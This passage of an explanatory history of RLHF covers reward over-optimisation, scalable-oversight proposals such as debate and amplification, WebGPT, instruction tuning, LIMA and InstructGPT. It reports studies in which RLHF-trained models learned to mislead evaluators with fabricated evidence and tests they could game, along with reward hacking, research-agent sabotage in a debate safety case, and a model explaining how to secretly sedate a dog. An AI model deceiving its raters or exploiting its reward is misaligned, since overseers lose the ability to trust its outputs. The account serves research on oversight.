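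A preference for longer answers isn't always a mistake. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes the bias partly to raters who unconsciously associate length with thoroughness, but a longer answer may really be more thorough, and some users ask for detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore leaves open whether a good reward model's scores should be entirely uncorrelated with length. The same difficulty arises in evaluation, and according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), many researchers now correct for length when they compare models.

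Developers have reduced the bias towards longer answers but not eliminated it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations between reward and length of about 0.27 to 0.47 before any correction, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that longer answers always rank higher. Developers had trained some of the tested reward models to have no length bias.

Correcting for length does not stop over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined newer methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. A length correction changed the balance between win rate and divergence, but quality still fell with further training, possibly more than before.

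### Attempts to reduce over-optimisation

The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still treats over-optimisation as a basic problem of RLHF, because the reward is at best a substitute for the real goal. Since 2025, researchers have tried to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes, or to limit how much the policy can exploit it.

Collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model between rounds of training is one way to keep it accurate. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, and going from three to four adds $0.29\,\beta d$. This fits the shrinking gains in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, where most methods improved little after the third round and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping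 the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest. These experiments used simulated raters and small models, with policies of at most 410 million weights.

New comparisons cost money, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes reweighting the old ones, giving more weight to those whose answers resemble what the current policy would write. With this method, the policy reached a higher final reward than with standard PPO, which stopped improving early. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead updates the reward model during training with information from the policy.

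*PIRA* (2025) notes that limits on the policy often prevent it from learning as much as it could. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces the usual penalty on each token's probability with one on the overall distribution of answers, which leaves the policy more freedom. It also introduces a measure that shows when the policy starts exploiting the reward model, so that developers can stop training in time.

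*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends both limiting the policy and improving the reward model. Limiting the policy does not repair an unreliable reward, and even an improved reward model can fail under too much optimisation. The evidence so far supports this cautious view, because the remedies delay or reduce over-optimisation but none has been shown to remove it.

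All of these remedies take the raters' judgements as the standard, and in experiments with a gold model the simulated rater is right by definition. They would not correct the raters' own mistakes, such as their misjudgements of the robot hand in 2017. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to move on to tasks where people cannot easily judge the output, and suggested training other models to help people judge it.

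## Judging book summaries and web answers that raters cannot easily check

A reward model learns from raters' choices, so it can reward only the qualities that raters notice. A rater can compare two summaries of a Reddit post after a minute or two of reading, but has to read a whole novel before comparing two summaries of it. Comparing two explanations in biology or law may require training the rater doesn't have. Researchers call the problem of supervising such tasks *scalable oversight*. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for using AI models to help the rater. OpenAI followed in 2021 with experiments on summaries of whole books and on answers researched on the web.

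### Three proposals from 2018

Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of a hundred-page design document and a question about the largest risks in carrying it out. Training then works as follows:

1. A person receives the question and asks an AI model several smaller questions that would help to answer it.
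2. The model answers them, and the person combines its answers into an answer to the original question.
3. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so that a program can produce many more examples without the person.
4. The first model trains on these examples, and the process repeats.

At first the model's answers are useless, and the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next.

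The researchers tested amplification on five kinds of puzzle. In one, a rule sends each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range, and the model has to say where a number ends up after the rule is applied up to 64 times. A question about 64 applications can be split into two questions about 32. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks this way.

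Debate uses an opponent to find faults that the judge would miss. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version of debate in which two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one model suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. The first model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or its solution.

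The judge follows a single line of argument, even if the complete case for each answer would be far too long to read. This can be enough when both debaters choose their best replies. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The debater must also give a count for each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is false, and the opponent points it out. The debater then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

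In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick calculations can check proposed answers to problems in the class NP. Irving and colleagues showed that perfect debaters could lead the same judge to the right answer for every problem in PSPACE, a class widely believed to be much larger. However, the honest debater in their proof might need an exponential amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed forms of debate in which the honest side needs far less computation, even against a dishonest opponent with exponentially more. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that such proofs define a correct answer by the person's judgements, so they do not protect against a mistaken judge.

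Debate works with real judges only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regarded whether this is true as a question for experiments. In their own experiment, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with 6 pixels, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. The debaters could not falsify a pixel in the way that a model arguing in words can make things up.

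Recursive reward modelling uses RLHF to train the rater's assistants. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), people first train a model on a task they can judge unaided. This model then helps them judge a harder task, and so on. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, for example, they would use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The method assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. The assistants must cover every quality that matters, because training can push a neglected one in an arbitrary direction. The researchers left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would grow into larger ones in the models it helps to train.

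### Summarising a book in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tested this kind of assistance on novels. Their raters needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as they needed to handle one small piece. The researchers therefore split the task:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 sections of around 600 tokens each.
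2. The model summarises each section in up to 128 tokens, using its summaries of earlier sections as context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises them in up to 192 tokens. This leaves about 20 summaries for the whole book.
4. The model summarises groups of up to 8 summaries in the same way until a single summary covers the book.

The same version of GPT-3 performed every step. Training largely followed the 2020 method, except that raters wrote the example summaries themselves. They saw only the text the model had summarised, either a section of the book or a list of earlier summaries. To limit the length bias found in 2020, the researchers asked raters which summary made better use of its length.

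This experiment also tested whether raters' time is better spent comparing summaries or writing them, which the Reddit work had left open. It used a model with 6 billion weights, and the same raters did both tasks for the first sections of each book. A policy trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons was about as good as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it was clearly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. Each comparison took 1.8 minutes to collect, while each written summary took 6.5 minutes.

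For the final test, Wu and colleagues had raters read whole books. They chose the 40 most popular books published in 2020, none of which the model had seen. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion weights, received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores but were much better on average. RLHF clearly improved on imitation with 175 billion weights, and less so with 6 billion.

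### Where the errors built up

The summaries of whole books scored much lower than the model's work on any single step, partly because a section can be misleading on its own. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model had only the section and some earlier summaries, and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A rater at the next level would check the new summary against text that contained this mistake, so a summary that repeated it would look accurate. Raters could therefore judge every later step correctly even though the final summary was wrong.

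Wu and colleagues considered letting raters consult the original text when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because the models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time and because it would have complicated the raters' task.

Splitting the book also loses information that matters only in combination. A clue in a mystery may seem trivial until the last chapter, and a character's growing resentment may show only in details too small for any chapter summary. Many of the final summaries read like lists of events. Training on all levels gave no better results than training on only the opening sections and the first summary that combined them, although more training on the upper levels was expected to help. The experiment shows that the accumulation of errors foreseen in 2018 can be a serious problem, but it used a fixed way of splitting books, and a model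 that chooses its own questions might do better.

### Answers with references

In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI researchers made answers easier to check by having the model collect supporting evidence. They connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser, where it could search with Bing, follow links, scroll, find words on a page and quote passages. The program saved each quotation with the page's title and address, and the model then wrote an answer from its quotations. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

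The model first imitated about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. Raters then supplied about 21,500 comparisons of answers, which took around 10 minutes each, compared with a few seconds in the Atari experiments. The full procedure had several steps:

1. Read the question, then the first answer and its references.
2. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
3. Mark how well the references support each claim and whether the claim is relevant.
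4. Do the same for the second answer.
5. Compare the answers on unsupported claims, irrelevant material, usefulness and coherence, and then choose the better one overall.

For most of the project, raters only had to give their final choice in 90% of comparisons. They counted a claim as supported if it was common knowledge or a reliable reference backed it up, which was quicker and less subjective than researching for themselves whether it was true. They agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73%.

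Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the raters' final choice. They had also tried training it to predict some of the raters' other answers, but this didn't noticeably improve its accuracy.

The best version used best-of-n sampling with 64 answers to each question. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half, and to the most popular Reddit answer 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the references and gave new raters only brief instructions. The demonstrators are the stricter standard because they had the same browser and followed similar criteria. But the comparison with demonstrators used the same procedure as the training data, so a model that exploited weaknesses in the procedure would have done well on it too.

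Choosing among 64 answers helped more than reinforcement learning. Answers chosen this way beat the imitation model's answers 68% of the time, while answers from a policy trained with PPO beat them 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggested that extra attempts let the model visit more websites, and that PPO might over-optimise the reward model more easily.

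References could also mislead. On a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, the model relied on a poor source and answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for choosing the references that raters will find most convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. A rater can check that a quotation supports a claim without learning that ten other pages contradict it. The researchers already saw signs of this problem in their model, which tended to accept the assumptions built into a question. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and suggested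 debate as a possible remedy, with models trained to find evidence on both sides. They also worried that users would trust answers too much because references make them look authoritative.

### RLHF and convincing mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to recognise. They chose two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for it. Human evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program. Evaluators could test it and had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience.

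For the questions, the researchers trained two policies with PPO. One used a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used one fitted to users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two very simple tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

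Evaluators approved outputs more often after training, but the share of correct outputs hardly rose. The table shows the evaluators' error rates before and after RLHF, and how often they accepted a wrong output.

| Task and training reward | Increase in approval | All evaluator errors | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
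| Questions, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's tests, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

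Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers trained policies on the true answers instead of the imperfect rewards, the policies became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

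The size of the effect in ordinary use is less certain. The models had only 7 billion weights, and the study covered just two tasks. Three minutes is too short for most people to read 5,000 tokens, so evaluators with more time might have caught many of the errors. The researchers didn't vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different ability. The programming reward was designed by hand to imitate human judgement, so the two question-answering results are more relevant to RLHF.

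The training included no instruction to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models in this study. As with the simulated hand in 2017, training had favoured whatever looked right to the judge, but this time the problem could not be fixed by correcting a camera angle.

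### Critiques written by models

Model-written critiques can help raters find such mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues, 2022), raters who saw these critiques found more flaws in answers, mostly minor but also some serious ones. They gave the answers lower ratings and took only slightly longer, because they had more to write. They edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. The model had learned from the same group of raters, so it may have missed some of the same flaws they did.

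In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless". But they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

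These experiments show that assistance can help raters notice real errors, but they are less informative about errors that training has made convincing. Wen and colleagues note that most research on assistance has not tested subtle, misleading errors, although Saunders and colleagues did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in the 2022 experiments, larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

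### Tests of debate up to 2026

Since 2023, several groups have tested debate with people and language models as judges. They often compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that when consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges in three such studies were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. Many of the judges' mistakes with human consultants happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

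*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of the favourable results come from experiments where the judge cannot see the reference material. Debaters can help such a judge by quoting the hidden text, but in many real tasks the judge has all the material and cannot understand it. The paper also warns that a liar may win by being more convincing. Its own approach has experts resolve their disagreements together, but it assumes that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, which oversight is partly meant to check.

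*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expertise to assess. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. It also rose on related topics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this rise was far from statistically significant, so there is little evidence that the benefit carries over. People who were very confident after a debate were more often right. Weaker AI models acting as judges did not correct themselves as people did, which matters because developers increasingly replace human ratings with AI feedback.

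*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* brings debate closer to RLHF by using it to set the rewards for a stronger model's answers. It also summarises research from 2025 on four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen. In all four games, oversight succeeded less often as that system grew stronger.

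*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI research agent from sabotaging its work, for example by producing false results. They would have to show that the agent is good at debate, that being good at debate means it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that occasional errors in that use are tolerable. The link between good debating and honesty depends heavily on the judge. In the 2026 experiment on scientific discoveries, people were wrong about 42% of the time after a debate, so a model trained on their verdicts could sometimes win with a false answer.

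## Teaching instructions from examples alone

In 2021, while OpenAI's raters compared book summaries and web answers, several other groups taught language models to follow instructions without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They rewrote existing research datasets as instructions with answers and used these for supervised fine-tuning. Researchers call this *instruction tuning*.

A base model tends to continue an instruction instead of carrying it out. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked a Google base model with 137 billion weights to translate "The dog runs." into French. The model wrote "The dog runs after the cat", which is a plausible continuation but not a translation.

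People got around this by presenting the task as unfinished text. They could write several English sentences with their French translations and end with a sentence whose translation was missing. This is *few-shot* prompting, and a prompt without worked examples is *zero-shot*. GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot than few-shot on tasks such as reading comprehension. Instruction tuning was meant to let models follow a plain request without examples.

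### Datasets rewritten as instructions

Researchers who pay crowdworkers to build a dataset have to explain the task, usually with a definition, a list of things to avoid, and good and bad examples. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected such instructions for 61 tasks, along with 193,000 inputs and answers, and called the collection Natural Instructions.

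They trained BART, a small language model with 140 million weights, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. It scored 32 on ROUGE, the measure of word overlap, with full instructions, and 13 when trained on the same tasks without instructions. Different parts of the instructions helped with different tasks. Adding the definition to a one-sentence prompt raised the score on classification tasks from 7 to 50, while adding good examples raised the score on question-writing tasks from 27 to 53.

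BART also beat GPT-3, which scored 24 despite being more than a thousand times larger. But this result depended on the bad examples in the instructions, which lowered both models' scores. Without them, GPT-3 scored 44 and BART 35. When Mishra and colleagues held out every task that involved writing questions, BART scored only 17 on those tasks, and GPT-3 scored 33. Copies of BART trained directly on each test task averaged 66, so training on a task still worked much better than following instructions for it.

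Wei and colleagues tried the idea with a model about a thousand times larger than BART. They wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets. In one kind of dataset, each entry has two sentences and a label for whether the second follows from the first. A template might turn "Rain stopped the match" and "The match finished early" into a question about whether the first sentence implies the second, followed by the possible answers. Some templates reversed the task, for example by having the model write a film review with a given opinion instead of identifying the opinion in a given review.

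They called the trained model FLAN. To test it on unfamiliar instructions, they sorted the datasets into 12 types of task. For each type they tested, they trained a separate version without any datasets of that type. The table compares FLAN with its base model. Translation scores use BLEU, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, 5 or 10 examples | FLAN, zero-shot |
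|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| Trivia questions | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Opinion of a film review | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Whether a statement follows from a text | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

In the first four rows, a few examples in the prompt helped the base model about as much as instruction tuning. The base model therefore already had most of these abilities, and tuning let it use them in response to a plain request. In the last row, only tuning helped. FLAN also beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when it used the best template for each dataset, chosen on separate data.

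Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already consist of continuing a text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference. Most of the seven require the model to finish a sentence or passage.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether training on many tasks was enough without instructions. They trained one version on only inputs and answers, and it averaged 37.3 across four types of task, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. A version given the name of the task and dataset instead of an instruction scored about 47. Training on more types of task improved results on types left out of training, and the gains had not levelled off after seven types.

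### The effect of model size

FLAN's gains depended on model size. Wei and colleagues repeated the training with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion weights. Instruction tuning made the two largest models substantially better at new tasks but made the three smallest worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, whereas a large model had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

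However, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, got gains from much smaller models. They trained T0, a model with 11 billion weights, on 39 datasets and held out four types of task. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 test datasets, although GPT-3 was 16 times larger. A version with 3 billion weights also improved on new tasks.

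Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations. T0 was built from a model that had first learned to fill in words removed from a text, which may prepare a model better than predicting only the next word. Its instructions were also more varied, because 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote them. For example, one instruction was written as if an administrator of the question site Quora were asking whether two posts were similar enough to merge.

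Extra instructions for each dataset made T0 more accurate and generally less sensitive to wording, but had almost no effect on FLAN. This fits the second explanation, although Sanh and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately. Either way, the limit of 8 billion weights came from FLAN's design, not from instruction tuning in general.

All these experiments used research datasets, whose answers are mostly short and easy to grade. These datasets contain few of the requests people make to an assistant, such as asking for advice or a letter. In OpenAI's 2022 test on users' requests, raters preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, to models trained on the FLAN and T0 data.

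### Examples written by models

Examples closer to users' requests take a lot of work to write, because someone has to invent each task and know how to solve it. *Self-Instruct* (2022) used a language model to do both. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the method starts with 175 instructions written by people. The model uses these to write new instructions with answers, a filter removes poor or repetitive ones, and the rest join the pool for the next round. The final collection is used for instruction tuning.

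Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, was trained on 52,000 requests produced with Self-Instruct and answers from text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Alpaca's own training used no comparisons, but comparisons had influenced the answers it was trained on. Alpaca is therefore evidence that examples can pass on some of the effects of feedback, but not that feedback is unnecessary.

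### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a stronger case for teaching by example. They trained a base model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 requests with answers. Of these, 750 came from online forums and how-to guides, 50 came from an expanded version of Natural Instructions, and the researchers wrote the other 200 themselves in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant.

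Raters then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new requests with other systems' answers, and could call a tie. LIMA won or tied 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. It also did better than a 65-billion-weight version of Alpaca trained on 52 times as many examples.

Zhou and colleagues explained this with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it the format and style for interacting with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough.

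Some further tests supported this view. In experiments with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not improve the results, but training on more varied requests and better answers did. LIMA was trained without any example conversations, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46.

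The comparison with text-davinci-003 doesn't show that examples work better than feedback, because the two models also differed in their pretraining. LIMA also had no reward model, but readers' votes had helped to select more than half of the answers it was trained on. The 400 answers from the question site Stack Exchange each had a score of at least 10, and the 150 stories were among the most popular posts on a Reddit forum.

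LIMA was also less reliable than commercial assistants. Zhou and colleagues reported that an unlucky sample during generation or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed how to refuse a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to secretly sedate a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an allergy drug and explained how to give it.

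### Copying style without knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, questioned whether preference tests like LIMA's measure ability at all. They trained base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights to imitate ChatGPT, using tens of thousands of its answers that people had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, and rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal or better.

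However, the imitation models did no better than their base models on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse. When asked how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another, the best imitation model copied the structure of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong. The crowdworkers often missed such errors because finding them takes expertise or a lot of time. Gudibande and colleagues had already left out coding requests for this reason.

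One likely reason is that a model can learn the same confident, orderly style from almost every training answer, while each fact appears in only a few answers and usually doesn't help with other questions. Gudibande and colleagues noted that their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data, and that ChatGPT had learned far more from pretraining than their base models had. More imitation data hardly improved the ratings, but a larger base model did.

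Imitating one narrow skill worked much better. After training on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, a model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions. Those examples cannot have contained most of the test answers, so the gain probably came partly from learning what kind of answer the test required, much as FLAN's tuning let people use abilities the base model already had.

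Zhou's and Gudibande's groups disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that examples quickly change its style. Zhou and colleagues began with a much larger base model, so learning the right style was enough to make their model, LIMA, useful. But they evaluated it mainly by people's preferences, which reveal little about how often its facts were wrong. Gudibande and colleagues did not train any model with human feedback, so their results cannot show that feedback would have done better.

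### What feedback adds to examples

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the following loss for each example answer $y$ to a request $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Suppose a language model answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half, and the example answer is "Paris". The loss is 0.69, and training makes "It's Paris" less likely even though it is also right. A reward model can give both answers a high score. It can also give a low score to a wrong answer that the language model writes, whereas an example only shows what to write instead. Lambert argues that RLHF generalises far better across subjects than instruction tuning because it judges whole answers and shows the model which kinds to avoid.

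Training on examples and reinforcement learning may also differ in how much they make a model forget. An example can be text the model would almost never have written, and training the model to produce it may disturb other abilities. Reinforcement learning works with answers the model already writes, so it can often improve them with smaller changes. Gudibande and colleagues found that more imitation data lowered accuracy on some tests, which they attributed to the difference between chat and test questions.

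Lambert's textbook discusses three studies on these questions, whose titles summarize their main claims: *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, *Retaining by Doing: On-Policy Data Mitigates Forgetting* and *RL's Razor: Why Online RL Forgets Less*. ("SFT" means supervised fine-tuning, and "on-policy" data is answers the model wrote itself.) These claims are about reinforcement learning in general and may hold less well for RLHF, since a policy can exploit a reward model more easily than an exact check of the answer.

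A 2021 experiment on book summaries gives more direct evidence on human feedback than the comparison between LIMA and text-davinci-003, because it kept the model and the raters the same. In that experiment, 10,000 comparisons between summaries improved the model more than 10,000 extra written summaries did, and took the raters much less time. However, the experiment covered only one task.

Lambert writes that instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions, and preference training then refines style and subtler qualities, with a smaller gain in ability. He adds that many researchers tried to replace RLHF with limited instruction tuning after ChatGPT appeared, but developers who want the best performance still need RLHF, despite its higher cost.

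A few thousand good examples, or fewer, can turn a strong base model into a usable assistant, but they add little general knowledge. The case for feedback is strongest where a model can already write a good answer but doesn't do so reliably. It is much less certain that feedback makes answers more accurate. Crowdworkers who compared ChatGPT with models trained to imitate it overlooked many false statements, and a reward model fitted to their choices would probably have rewarded the imitation models' confident style.

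## InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method OpenAI had used for Reddit summaries to almost anything users asked of GPT-3. They called the resulting models InstructGPT and trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Raters in the summarisation experiments had known what the model was supposed to do, but InstructGPT's raters had to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted before judging which answer came closest.

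### Prompts from raters and users

OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which let customers' programs send text to the model and receive a continuation. People rarely sent it plain instructions, so the researchers had too few to start from. They asked raters to invent tasks, write instructions with several worked examples, and write prompts for uses that customers had described when applying for access. In January 2021, OpenAI released a first model trained only on example answers. People tried it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models, and their prompts became the main source for the later stages. OpenAI notified them that it might use their prompts for training.

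The researchers removed near-duplicates, filtered out personal details and took at most 200 prompts from any one user. They tested the models only on prompts from users who had not contributed to the training data. Raters sorted the prompts into ten types. The examples in the table are modeled on ones the researchers wrote to resemble real requests.

| Type of request | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
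| Writing new text | 45.6% | A short story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| General questions | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | A conversation with a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | A Spanish translation of a sentence |
| Summarising | 4.2% | A summary for a seven-year-old |
| Classification | 3.5% | How sarcastic a text is, from 1 to 10 |
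| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% | The moral of a story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | All the place names in an article |
| Other | 3.5% | |

More than 96% of the data was in English. About a quarter of the prompts set an explicit condition, such as a maximum length.

### Three datasets for three stages

Training followed the same three stages as in 2020. A team of about 40 raters supplied the human judgements.

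| Stage | Prompts from raters | Prompts from users | What raters provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The raters wrote less than the first row suggests. Many of its prompts combine one instruction with different sets of worked examples, and the answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for raters' prompts and 88 for users' prompts.

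Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised models on these examples for 16 passes. After the first pass, the models got worse at predicting example answers they had not trained on, which is normally a reason to stop. The team continued because further passes improved both the answers' reward-model scores and the raters' opinions of them. They kept the version with the highest reward-model score, so even the supervised models benefited indirectly from the comparisons used to train the reward model.

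InstructGPT used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of all three sizes. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could predict raters' choices slightly better, but its training was less stable and using it would have made PPO require much more compute.

### Learning from rankings

In the GPT-2 experiments, raters picked the best of four answers, which left the order of the other three unknown. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank all the answers, with ties allowed. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so 4 answers give 6 pairs and 9 give 36. The 33,207 prompts in the training set could yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped.

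When labelers rank 9 answers to a prompt, each answer occurs in 8 of the resulting pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model could train on the same answer up to 8 times in one pass, and it overfitted. They therefore treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example, so that the pairs contributed to the same weight update. This also saved computation, because the model needed to score each of the 9 answers only once for all 36 pairs.

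The loss for one prompt is the average of the Bradley-Terry losses over its pairs:

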